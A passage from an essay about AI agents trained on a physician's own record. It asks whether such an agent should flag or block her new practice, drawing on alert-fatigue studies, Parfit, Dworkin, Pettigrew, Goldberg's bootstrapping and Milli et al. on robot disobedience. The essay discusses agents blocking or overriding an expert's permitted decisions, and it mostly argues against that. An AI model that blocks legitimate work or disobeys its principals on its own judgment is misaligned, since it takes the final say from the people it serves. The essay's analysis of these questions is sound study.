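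Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia support this (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). One doctor compared clearing alerts to a game of whack-a-mole, but some said that even an alert they dismissed quickly could be a useful prompt. A doctor who recognises an alert from its title may need only a second to decide correctly that it doesn't apply.

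Unadopted suggestions are hard to interpret in software development too. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. Of the 383 unadopted AI suggestions the researchers examined, 28.7% were wrong, and another 24.0% concerned problems the programmer had fixed in a different way. But the researchers chose these 383 from suggestions that had received a reply. Programmers left most of the AI reviewers' comments unanswered, and there is no way to tell from the lack of a reply whether they had read them.

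The opposite mistake is to count every accepted warning as a success. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that a programmer can apply a suggested edit or close the discussion without repairing the fault. In Seoul, the computer log recorded only 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden. The review raised the count to 355 because many doctors had withdrawn an order and then prescribed the same thing within 48 hours.

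To distinguish fatigue from good judgment, researchers have to establish whether each flag was right. They could ask reviewers who don't know what the expert did, or plant flags with a known answer, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. They also need some evidence that the expert looked at the flag, such as the time spent on it or what the expert remembers of it a minute later. And they have to follow the case afterwards, since the expert may dismiss the flag and then act on it, or accept it and later undo the change. A comparison group would also help. In the kidney trial, the software recorded when it would have alerted doctors in the comparison group but didn't show them the alerts, so Samal and colleagues could see what doctors did without the warning.

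The most informative measure would compare how often the expert overrides correct flags with how often they override false alarms. An expert who is using judgment will override far more of the false alarms. As fatigue sets in, the two rates should move closer together, because the expert no longer reads closely enough to tell the flags apart. A single override rate for both kinds of flag can hide this change, since it can stay at 90% throughout.

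### One agent can do both kinds of harm

The agent can block the physician's improvements when she obeys its flags, and it can't protect anyone when she ignores them. Both problems can occur in the same month, because she can obey some flags and ignore others.

Suppose that when she examines a flag pointing to real erosion, she always corrects the order, and when she examines a false alarm, she wrongly gives in a quarter of the time. The agents from the earlier example would then do this much harm each month:

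| | Broad agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms she examines** | 9 | 5.6 |
| **Improvements she gives up** | 2.25 | 1.4 |
| **Cases of erosion that get through** | 3 | 1.6 |

Both agents do both kinds of harm, but the selective agent does less of each, so reducing false alarms doesn't have to increase erosion. Park and colleagues found the same combination on a small scale in real records, where doctors wrongly ignored 15 relevant alerts and wrongly followed 8 irrelevant ones.

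Whether an expert heeds a flag may depend on how familiar the decision is. When a patient had never had one of the painkillers that Massmann and colleagues studied, clinicians kept the original order after the warning only 4% of the time. When the patient had taken one before, they kept it after a similar warning 51% of the time. The difference could reflect sound judgment, since having tolerated a drug before is some evidence that it is safe for that patient, or it could reflect habit.

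The physician's response to her agent could change in the same way over time. When she orders her first five-day courses, she has read the trial but hasn't yet seen her own patients recover, so a flag could easily persuade her to go back to ten days. After 50 patients have done well, she will probably dismiss the flag without reading it. If the agent keeps raising it, she may get used to dismissing flags in general, including a correct one about an order she has rushed. Without any change in how it works, the agent would have kept her from improving at first and later failed to stop her standards from eroding.

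Her mistakes are likely to cluster on busy shifts, when she also has the least time to examine flags. Suppose she examines 80% of the selective agent's flags on average but only 40% on busy shifts. If all the erosion happens on those shifts, she will catch 1.2 cases a month instead of 2.4.

When the physician is rushed, her response to a flag may also depend on which button is easier to press. The junior doctors in Australia described clicking alerts away automatically. In the kidney trial, the alert came with orders already ticked, and chart reviews found four prescriptions that doctors had apparently signed by mistake. One patient discovered the error when an unfamiliar drug appeared on a visit summary. If the physician can dismiss a flag with one click, she will tend to do so when rushed, even if her standard has eroded. If she has to type a reason to keep her five-day order but can restore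 the ten-day one with a click, she will tend to undo her own improvement when rushed.

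## Who has the final say over how the expert works?

If the agent can block the physician's orders, or makes overriding so tiresome that she gives up, a record of her past work decides how she treats her patients. Someone defending the agent could reply that she has lost nothing, because the standard it enforces is her own. The argument against that reply has four steps:

1. The record is evidence of what she counted as good work when she signed those orders. It isn't the standard itself.
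2. A competent expert can change her standard, and she then works by the new one.
3. An agent that blocks an order because it departs from the record puts her earlier judgment above her current one.
4. Her earlier self had no right to overrule her, so an agent acting for that earlier self has no such right either.

The claim that an earlier self has no authority over a later one is less obvious than the difference between a record and a standard. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, mostly through cases about dementia and lost ideals.

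### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but worries that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever asks for it, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a later self and not as him. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

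Parfit notes that most people think someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them. If so, the wife is free to consent. But she may feel that the young man she married has in a sense ceased to exist, and that only he could have released her. Parfit thinks her feeling makes more sense if a person's survival is like a nation's. It consists of connections that can weaken by degrees, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He doesn't claim that this view of identity proves the wife right.

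The physician never asked the agent for a promise, so the agent differs from the wife even if it looks similarly loyal to the person who trained it. Switching from ten days to five also hardly weakens the physician's connection to her past, because she remembers the old orders and still wants to cure people without giving them needless drugs.

Even if she had changed beyond recognition over 20 years, calling her a new self wouldn't help the agent. Parfit finds it plausible that I can bind only my present self, much as I can bind only myself and not other people. If the earlier physician was in effect someone else, she is like the previous holder of the job, who can leave advice but can't overrule the doctor now treating the patient. If she was the same person, she can change her mind. (She might also choose to bind herself in advance, which is a separate question.)

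Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, gives people's earlier decisions more authority, so his view is a harder test of the argument. He asks whether doctors should follow instructions that people wrote, while competent, about their care if they developed dementia. The answer depends on why we respect people's decisions. Dworkin prefers the reason that people are entitled to shape their own lives by their own values. This includes giving instructions about a later illness, so he thinks those instructions keep their authority even when the patient now wants the opposite. If the reason were instead that people usually know their own interests best, old instructions would carry little weight, because their writers had never experienced dementia.

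Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy* and accepts that it has harsh results. If a patient with severe dementia begs for treatment that they once refused in writing, he thinks giving it would violate their right to autonomy, though he allows that we might find it inhumane to refuse.

Even this view doesn't support the agent, because Dworkin thinks an earlier decision stands only if the person didn't change their mind while still competent. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. If he is sane when he pleads for blood, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. The physician is competent, and her five-day orders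 are a new decision.

Dworkin also requires an actual decision about the circumstances the person is now in. He mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a patient's care by arguing that the patient had been a vital man who enjoyed physical activity. Such guesses may help others work out what is best for a patient, Dworkin says, but they aren't the patient's own decision. Autonomy lets people build their own lives, so others may not choose for them whatever looks most consistent with their habits. An agent that infers "ten days" from two years of orders makes that kind of choice for the physician, who never decided how she would treat pneumonia after a trial she hadn't yet read.

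Dworkin's theory would even protect some of her worse decisions. He distinguishes someone who gives in to temptation from someone who has lost the capacity to run their life, and thinks the first is still exercising autonomy. A physician who cuts a corner at the end of a long shift hasn't lost that capacity. But the theory is about people's control over their own lives. A surgeon who is a Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood for himself, but not for a patient who wants it. The erosion of the physician's standards harms her patients, so her autonomy can't be the only consideration.

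Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that Dworkin gives earlier instructions too much power and that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people tend to overestimate how much an illness will harm their well-being. Patients often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values that led them to write the instructions. Dresser wants doctors and families to consider how each choice would affect the patient now and to reject those that would cause pain or distress. *Advance decisions in dementia* also disputes Dworkin's view, arguing that patients with dementia keep some right to decide for themselves.

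If ignorance of the future is a reason to limit a directive, it's a stronger reason to limit the record. Someone who writes a directive has at least tried to imagine what is coming, whereas the physician was only treating the patient in front of her. Dresser's argument doesn't prove that the physician's new standard is better, though. It protects later patients because of their present interests, even though they may be poor judges of their own care. In the physician's case, the present interests that need protecting are her patients'.

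### When an old standard still deserves weight

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes two ways of losing a desire, one of which is changing our view of what is worth wanting. He thinks we can then usually ignore the old desire, because it depended on a judgment we now reject. This applies to the physician if she now thinks ten days is too long.

At other times a desire just fades. Parfit writes that from the age of 7 until he was 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never came to think that poetry mattered less. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and says most of us would find that hard to believe. In Carroll and colleagues' version, described earlier, the would-be poet comes to dislike the life once he has it. Parfit never became a poet, so he had no such experience to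 put him off.

The original case is closer to some kinds of erosion. Suppose a surgeon used to phone every patient a week after the operation, but gradually lost interest and stopped, without ever deciding that the calls were useless. On Parfit's account, her old enthusiasm gives her little or no reason to start again. But if the calls caught infections early, her patients' safety gives her a very good reason to. An agent would then be right to flag the missing calls, to protect her patients rather than out of loyalty to her former self.

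Parfit makes an exception for changes of mind that are a kind of corruption. He says that ideals fade, that judgment often declines, and that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions. People who believe they are becoming less wise should, in his view, give more weight to what they used to think. But they must still believe what they used to believe, even if they care about it less. A physician who recognises her own decline therefore already agrees with her earlier standard, and a flag only has to remind her of it. If she doesn't recognise it, the change alone doesn't show that she has declined, because she would also have changed if she had improved.

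Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would give the past a more definite share in the decision. The book is about people whose values change during their lives, such as Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. Pettigrew proposes that they choose by a weighted average of how much their different selves value each outcome. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes treating oneself as a collective of selves with different values.

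For the physician, suppose her earlier self would rate a ten-day course at 10 and a five-day course at 4, while her current self rates them at 5 and 9. If her earlier self has weight w and her current self has the rest, five days wins when

$$4w + 9(1 - w) > 10w + 5(1 - w)$$

which is true whenever w is below 0.4. An agent that enforces the record sets w to 1.

The ratings are invented, and it's doubtful whether anyone can compare numbers from different selves this way. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. There may also be nothing to average if the trial changed only the physician's beliefs about antibiotics and not her values.

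Pettigrew argues that a past self's values sometimes deserve weight because that self made a sacrifice that benefits the present self. Suppose the physician gave up two years of weekends to collect data for a study, and the early results won her a promotion. She might then owe it to her earlier self to finish the study, even if it now bores her. It wouldn't follow that she owes it to her earlier self to prescribe each patient five more days of antibiotics. Pettigrew's theory is also about how she should choose, so letting software enforce those weights against her would need a further argument.

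One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare doesn't require choosing any weights. It allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. Blocking a five-day order fails this test because the physician's current self would rather have no agent. Quietly shortening a ten-day order would also fail if her earlier self would have objected. When her selves disagree this sharply, the agent cannot intervene. That would make it useless for many purposes, but it leaves the decision with the doctor treating the patient.

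### Experiences that change the person who is judging

Some changes are hard to judge both before and after they happen. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it, or if it changes your core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first kind with the durian, a fruit that some people love and others despise. Hearing that it smells like dead rats won't tell you what it tastes like or whether you would enjoy it. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's definition of the second kind, an experience that substantially changes a person's point of view.

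A shorter course of antibiotics probably isn't transformative, because the physician can learn most of what matters from a trial. A better example is a physician who spends a month in hospital as a patient and afterwards cares much more about getting people home. Her old orders were reasonable given what she knew, but she didn't yet know what a month on a ward is like. Her earlier self had no opinion of that experience for the agent to recover.

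The expert's current opinion isn't neutral either. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) opens with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. His minions all tell you the choice is easy, but they have already joined him. Similarly, a doctor's delight with her new methods is only weak evidence that they are better.

Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick one option. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. So if the agent talks the physician back into ten-day courses, or into five-day ones, and she is grateful a year later, her gratitude doesn't prove that the agent was right to interfere.

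Improvement can also make people harsher about their earlier work. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the finished book will fall short of them, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Pettigrew uses her to show how hard it is to choose when the choice will change what you value. If she writes the book and an agent then learns her standard from it, the agent will hold her second novel to a standard she outgrew by writing the first.

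### Skill that goes beyond the record

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, give another reason to be careful about what a record contains. They use Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model of skill, in which learners begin with explicit rules and depend on them less as they gain experience. A novice nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything.

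According to the Dreyfuses, when things are going normally, experts "do what normally works" rather than make decisions. If this is right, the agent will learn mostly from routine work, in which an expert may do much the same as a competent person following the rules. Expertise matters more in unusual cases, but these are rare in the record, and the right decision in them may well be to depart from usual practice.

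A few people go beyond ordinary expertise to what Rousse and Scapini call mastery. They experiment deliberately to widen what they can do, and some end up changing their whole field. Rousse and Scapini also say that good judgment includes respecting a field's standards and recognizing when a situation calls for breaking or revising them. An agent that treats every departure from an earlier standard as a decline would object to a master more often than to a colleague who has stopped learning.

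Rousse and Scapini defend the Dreyfus model but acknowledge that it is controversial. Some philosophers think conscious thought plays a larger part in expert action than the model allows. The expertise researcher Fernand Gobet argues that experts use stored patterns to guide a selective search, and that the model badly underestimates the role of analysis. If Gobet is right, an agent with a good enough record might recover more of an expert's skill than the Dreyfuses would expect. The agent would then have a more accurate picture of how she worked in the years the record covers, but that wouldn't give it any more right to decide how she works now.

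The agent can reasonably ask the physician for her reasons, but it shouldn't treat a poor explanation as proof of a poor decision. Rousse and Scapini think an explanation can only approximate the intuition behind a judgment, so she may be right even when she writes something vague. But they also think good judgment includes some grasp of why things are going well or badly. "I just know" shouldn't be enough when other people bear the risk, especially since a doctor who has slipped into hasty habits may feel just as sure of herself.

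### How an expert loses the final say in practice

The physician could lose authority without anyone deciding to take it from her. Suppose the agent requires a written reason each time she departs from her earlier standard. At 40 departures a month and three minutes each, that would take her two hours a month. Her workload would then influence which improvements she makes. If the agent also judges whether her reasons are good enough, she needs permission from a model of her earlier practice to change how she works.

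She may also defer to the agent when it is wrong, as the medical students often did with bad advice about tissue images, even though they knew the correct rule. The students weren't experts facing a model of their own work, and her experience might protect her. But a warning that she would normally do something else may be harder to dismiss than a stranger's opinion.

Rousse and Scapini describe a construction project manager with 15 years of experience who watched a language model analyse a coordination problem and draft a reply within seconds. He objected, "That's not my voice. People will know I didn't write this." The draft's unfamiliar style gave him a reason to examine it critically. If the model had learned from his old emails, the draft might have sounded like him, and he might have sent it without noticing that he no longer agreed with it.

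An employer can take authority from the physician by using the record to measure her performance. Suppose the hospital's software reports how closely each doctor's work matches their own past practice. Her score for typical pneumonia would drop from 100% to zero in the month she switched from ten days of treatment to five. A manager who sees only the score might bring it up at her annual review, and an insurer might ask her to explain it before paying for treatment. She would then need other people's approval to prescribe five days, even though nobody at the hospital had ever decided that ten was right.

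The record could also be used against the doctor in court. Negligence law generally compares a doctor with other reasonably competent doctors, so departing from her own habits shouldn't make her negligent. But if a patient relapsed after a five-day course, the patient's lawyer could produce a log showing that she had dismissed a computer's warning. She would then have to explain that the warning was based only on her own past practice.

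Obeying the agent wouldn't necessarily protect the doctor. If a patient had a serious reaction on the eighth day of an antibiotic, she might have to explain why she kept prescribing ten-day courses after reading that five days was enough. "The agent flagged my order" would be a poor answer, since she was the one who knew about the trial. But a doctor who worries about lawsuits may still find it safer to have no overrides in the log.

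Rousse and Scapini argue that when people work with AI, a human has to vouch for the result and answer for what goes wrong. That is reasonable if the human can also refuse the system's advice. If a hospital lets the agent block an expert's orders but still holds her responsible for the outcome, she will be blamed for decisions she tried to change.

### Other people's claims on her work

Having the final say over how she works should not exempt a physician from every check. Patients can refuse treatment, colleagues can challenge it, and regulators can stop her from practising. But these checks don't imply that her earlier self should have a say as well.

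Her patients are entitled to treatment that works and to honest information about its risks, and her colleagues and the regulator can insist that she practise competently. None of them needs the record to make these claims. Any of them could object to five-day courses if the evidence were against such courses. They could equally have objected to the ten-day courses, even though she had prescribed them for years.

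Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences. This is partly because preferences change and some are unacceptable. Such an agent might check the physician's orders against a hospital guideline that doctors and patients had helped to write. If the guideline allowed a five-day course, the agent would have no reason to object to one, no matter how many years she had been prescribing ten days.

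Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish changes that come from learning from changes in what someone values. In the first case, a system can try to serve what the person would want if they were better informed. A sound trial in favour of five days would then support the physician's new practice over her old one. If her values have changed, neither the old nor the new set is necessarily better informed, and the researchers see no easy answer. They doubt that averaging across a person's different selves would solve the problem, partly because it ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

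The physician might still doubt herself. Parfit considers the sceptical question of why I should assume that I am more likely to be right now than I was before. He finds some force in it, but points out that if I should give equal weight to views that are as likely to be right as mine, I have to include those of other well-informed people as well as my own past views. A physician who is unsure about five-day courses therefore has at least as much reason to ask a specialist, who may also have read the trial, as to consult her old orders.

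Her past sometimes does matter to other people's claims. If more of her patients have been coming back to hospital since she changed her practice, a record of what she used to do can help her colleagues find the cause, though the reason to intervene is that patients are falling ill again. A patient may also have chosen a surgeon for her cautious approach and agreed to an operation on that understanding. The surgeon then owes that patient the cautious approach, or at least a conversation before the operation. But the claim belongs to the patient, who can waive it.

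The reply is weakest when nobody else can judge the work. Suppose only three surgeons in a country perform a certain operation, there is no guideline, and each does it differently. One surgeon's own earlier results may be the best comparison available. That would justify a flag, and perhaps a video review by the other two, but not a block, because her earlier method is also largely untested.

Outside checks can be out of date too, as Kaiser Permanente's allergy warning was, so colleagues and regulators may not use their authority over the physician well. But unlike the person she was two years ago, they can consider the trial when she shows it to them, and they may change the rule, as Kaiser's southern region did.

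## When should the earlier standard prevail?

The physician may have been a better doctor in the past, even if her earlier self has no right to overrule her. If so, her patients would gain from an agent that held her to her old practice, whatever she now thinks of it. Psychologists have found evidence that points this way. A simple formula copied from an expert's own decisions often predicts outcomes better than the expert does.

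### A copy that beats the original

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used questionnaire scores to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that multiplied each of a patient's 11 scores by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

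When Goldberg compared the predictions with the real diagnoses, 86% of the formulas did better than the psychologists they imitated. The gain was typically small, with the average correlation with the diagnoses rising from 0.28 to 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

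A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. Psychologists get bored, tired or ill, so they may rate the same scores differently on different days, and those random differences can only make their ratings less accurate. A formula gives the same answer every time. It also loses something, since it leaves out whatever the psychologist knew that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

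$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here r<sub>a</sub> is the psychologist's accuracy. R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and R<sub>s</sub> measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the agreement between those two sums. C measures the valid knowledge that neither sum includes. The copy follows its own formula perfectly, so R<sub>s</sub> becomes 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G × R<sub>e</sub>.

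For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency therefore adds about 0.072 to accuracy, and losing the extra knowledge subtracts about 0.046. The net gain is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg measured.

Later studies mostly agree. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The copies did better than the people in 42 of the tasks, but the average gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). *Determinants of linear judgment*, a larger analysis of 259 task settings, also found that copies had a smaller advantage over people with more expertise. This may be because experts use combinations of facts that a weighted sum leaves out.

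An agent that has learned the physician's old practice could sometimes make better decisions than she does. If she usually treats a certain kind of patient for ten days but now and then orders seven for no particular reason, the agent's drafts would remove that variation.

### Consistency doesn't favour the old standard

This research supports holding an expert to a consistent standard, but not necessarily to an old one. Goldberg compared each psychologist with a formula fitted to ratings from the same study, not to ratings from years before. If the physician now orders five days every time, a copy of her new practice would be as consistent as a copy of her old one.

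It's also doubtful that the copies do well because they capture each expert's personal wisdom. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how he and Corrigan tested this on five sets of predictions. They replaced the weights learned from the judges with random ones, keeping only the direction of each weight, so that a higher exam score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the correlation with the true outcome.

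| What people predicted | The judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| **Students' grades (Illinois judges)** | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| **Students' grades (Oregon judges)** | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| **Faculty ratings of graduate students** | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| **Values assigned to shapes in a laboratory** | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

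Random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights beat both in every row. Choosing relevant facts and adding them up consistently apparently mattered much more than weighting them as a particular expert would. This weakens the case for an agent built from one person's record. If the physician's judgments vary too much, a hospital guideline that she and her colleagues have agreed on could make her more consistent, and someone can update it when a new trial comes out.

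A copy also repeats any mistake that the expert makes regularly. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of the method, describes an early study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. A formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely but had little relation to the corn's yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. An agent trained on those experts would consistently overrate long ears. Similarly, if ten days was always too long, the physician's agent will keep making that mistake.

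### The broken leg

Other formulas are fitted to outcomes instead of to an expert's decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that such formulas predict at least as well as clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a later analysis of 136 comparisons. Formulas did clearly better in 46% of them, people did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two performed similarly in the rest.

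Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers set up the contest. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them relapse. Someone who knows only the records can't do better than predict a relapse for all 100, which will be right 70 times. So counting past outcomes must win if the future resembles the past and the score is the average over many cases. The argument applies to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the person and the formula have the same data.

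Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. Suppose a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he'll stay at home this Friday, but a formula that doesn't account for broken legs will still give him a 90% chance of going.

A trial favouring five-day courses gives the physician a reason to depart from her past practice for every patient. Her record doesn't include the trial, and the agent can't learn from her past orders whether five days would have worked. For two years she gave typical patients ten days, so the record contains no outcomes for similar patients who had five.

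People are often valuable because they notice such facts, even if they combine them badly. Dawes describes a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors' overall ratings of severity were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. But the features the same doctors recorded predicted survival once a formula combined them. An agent might therefore help the physician most by combining what she observes, provided she can add new features to the list.

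Experts can also see exceptions where there are none. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release people before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation, the researchers worked out how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge, and compared it with what happened.

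The judges were making exceptions in individual cases, which isn't the same as changing a general practice after reading a trial. Still, their record gives the physician a reason to be suspicious of a run of exceptions. If she keeps finding that patients are special cases, the agent can ask her to write down what makes each one special, so that someone can check later whether those patients did better.

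### Some changes have no reason at all

An expert may depart from an earlier standard because their judgement has evolved or eroded, or because they would have decided differently on another day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's decisions vary in this way when they face a hard moral choice. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life expectancy after a transplant. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

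The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same pair of patients about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers less often when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the advantages were more evenly divided.

These participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors may be more consistent. But a physician who reverses her decision on one in ten borderline cases hasn't necessarily improved or declined. Her earlier decision isn't a standard she has abandoned, and the agent has no reason to prefer it to the later one. The agent could show her both decisions and ask her to reconsider the case.

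Noise is easy to rule out once a change becomes regular. Suppose the physician randomly ordered a five-day course for one patient in five. The chance of eight five-day courses in a row would be 0.2<sup>8</sup>, or about 1 in 390,000. After a month of five-day courses, then, the agent can be confident that her practice has changed, and smoothing out her bad days no longer justifies keeping to ten days.

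The agent still won't know whether the change is a good one. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An agent should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The researchers had every answer the participants gave but couldn't tell which explanation was right, so they conclude that a system needs people's reasons as well as their choices.

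### When a robot should disobey

The same argument about noise can justify an agent that refuses orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed a person who gives a robot one order after another. The person knows what they want but sometimes picks the wrong order, and is less likely to pick one the worse it is. One robot does whatever the latest order tells it to. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits the estimate. The second robot's advantage is

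$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\,]$$

where R is how good an action is by the person's own preferences and 𝔼 means the average over all the situations that might arise.

Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of the orders, this advantage is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot has reason to disobey. Like Goldberg's formulas, the robot averages out the person's mistakes. The advantage is eventually largest with people who make many mistakes, though the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

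The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. If the physician's standard changes, her old orders are evidence about a standard she no longer holds. A robot that keeps averaging them in will treat her new orders as further mistakes.

The robot can also fail if its model lacks something the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that mattered disobeyed more often than they should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the robot that followed orders. An agent whose model includes drugs and doses, but can't represent "a new trial supports this", is like a robot with a missing feature. It will be most confident that the physician is wrong when she knows something its model leaves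 out.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. When it has only one order to interpret, it should nearly always be able to find preferences that make the order sensible. If it often can't, its model is probably incomplete, and it should obey. In their simulations, when the model lacked a feature, a robot that made this check during its first ten orders did better than one that didn't. When the model included every feature, the check made the robot do no worse. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

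That advice assumes the person giving the orders is also the one who benefits. When the physician's orders get worse, an agent that obeys them harms her patients.

### Slides that the expert can't see

The best reason to keep an old record is that people can get used to a lower standard without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas away from the joints. After a flight in 1981, engineers found heat damage to a seal for the first time. The design didn't allow for such damage, but they analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable, and flew again. As more shuttles came back safely with damaged seals, the engineers came to expect damage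 that had once been a warning.

Comparing each flight with the original design, not just the previous flight, would have revealed how far the accepted level of damage had moved. The physician's agent could make the same kind of comparison for her. If she used to examine every patient before stopping an antibiotic, and over two years that has fallen to nine in ten, then seven in ten, then half, she may honestly believe that she works as she always did. A chart of her own record would be strong evidence that her practice had changed.

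Vaughan's account also shows why it isn't enough to ask an expert for reasons. The shuttle engineers had reasons, wrote them down and took them through the official reviews. But much of their confidence came from the fact that nothing had gone wrong yet. The physician could make the same mistake if she defended skipping examinations because none of her patients had come back. If the complication is rare, she could skip dozens of examinations before a patient came back with it. A trial that compared five days with ten is better evidence because, if five days were worse, the trial would have had a fair chance of showing it.

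Research on ageing doctors also seems at first to support the earlier standard. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 studies of how the quality of care varies with a doctor's experience. In 32 of them, doctors who had been in practice longer did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. If doctors get worse with time, an agent that preserves how they worked at their best seems valuable.

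But many of those studies judged doctors by current knowledge or current guidelines. A doctor who learned the right treatment in 1980 and never changed it would score worse every time the guidelines improved. The reviewers suspected that this partly explained the results, because older doctors may be slower to take up new treatments. An agent that held such a doctor to the standard of 1980 would preserve the problem the studies found. Most of the research also compared older doctors with younger ones instead of following the same doctors through their careers, so it can't show how much any one doctor declined.

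The two kinds of decline require different agents. An agent can help a doctor who has stopped examining patients by reminding her what she used to do, but a doctor who still prescribes what she learned in medical school needs to know what has changed since.

### New practices that turn out badly

Resisting a new practice will sometimes protect patients, because doctors adopt some treatments before anyone has tested them properly. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 363 of them, researchers tested a practice that doctors already used. The practice was worse than a simpler or older alternative, or no better, in 146 of these articles (40%), and the test supported it in 138 (38%).

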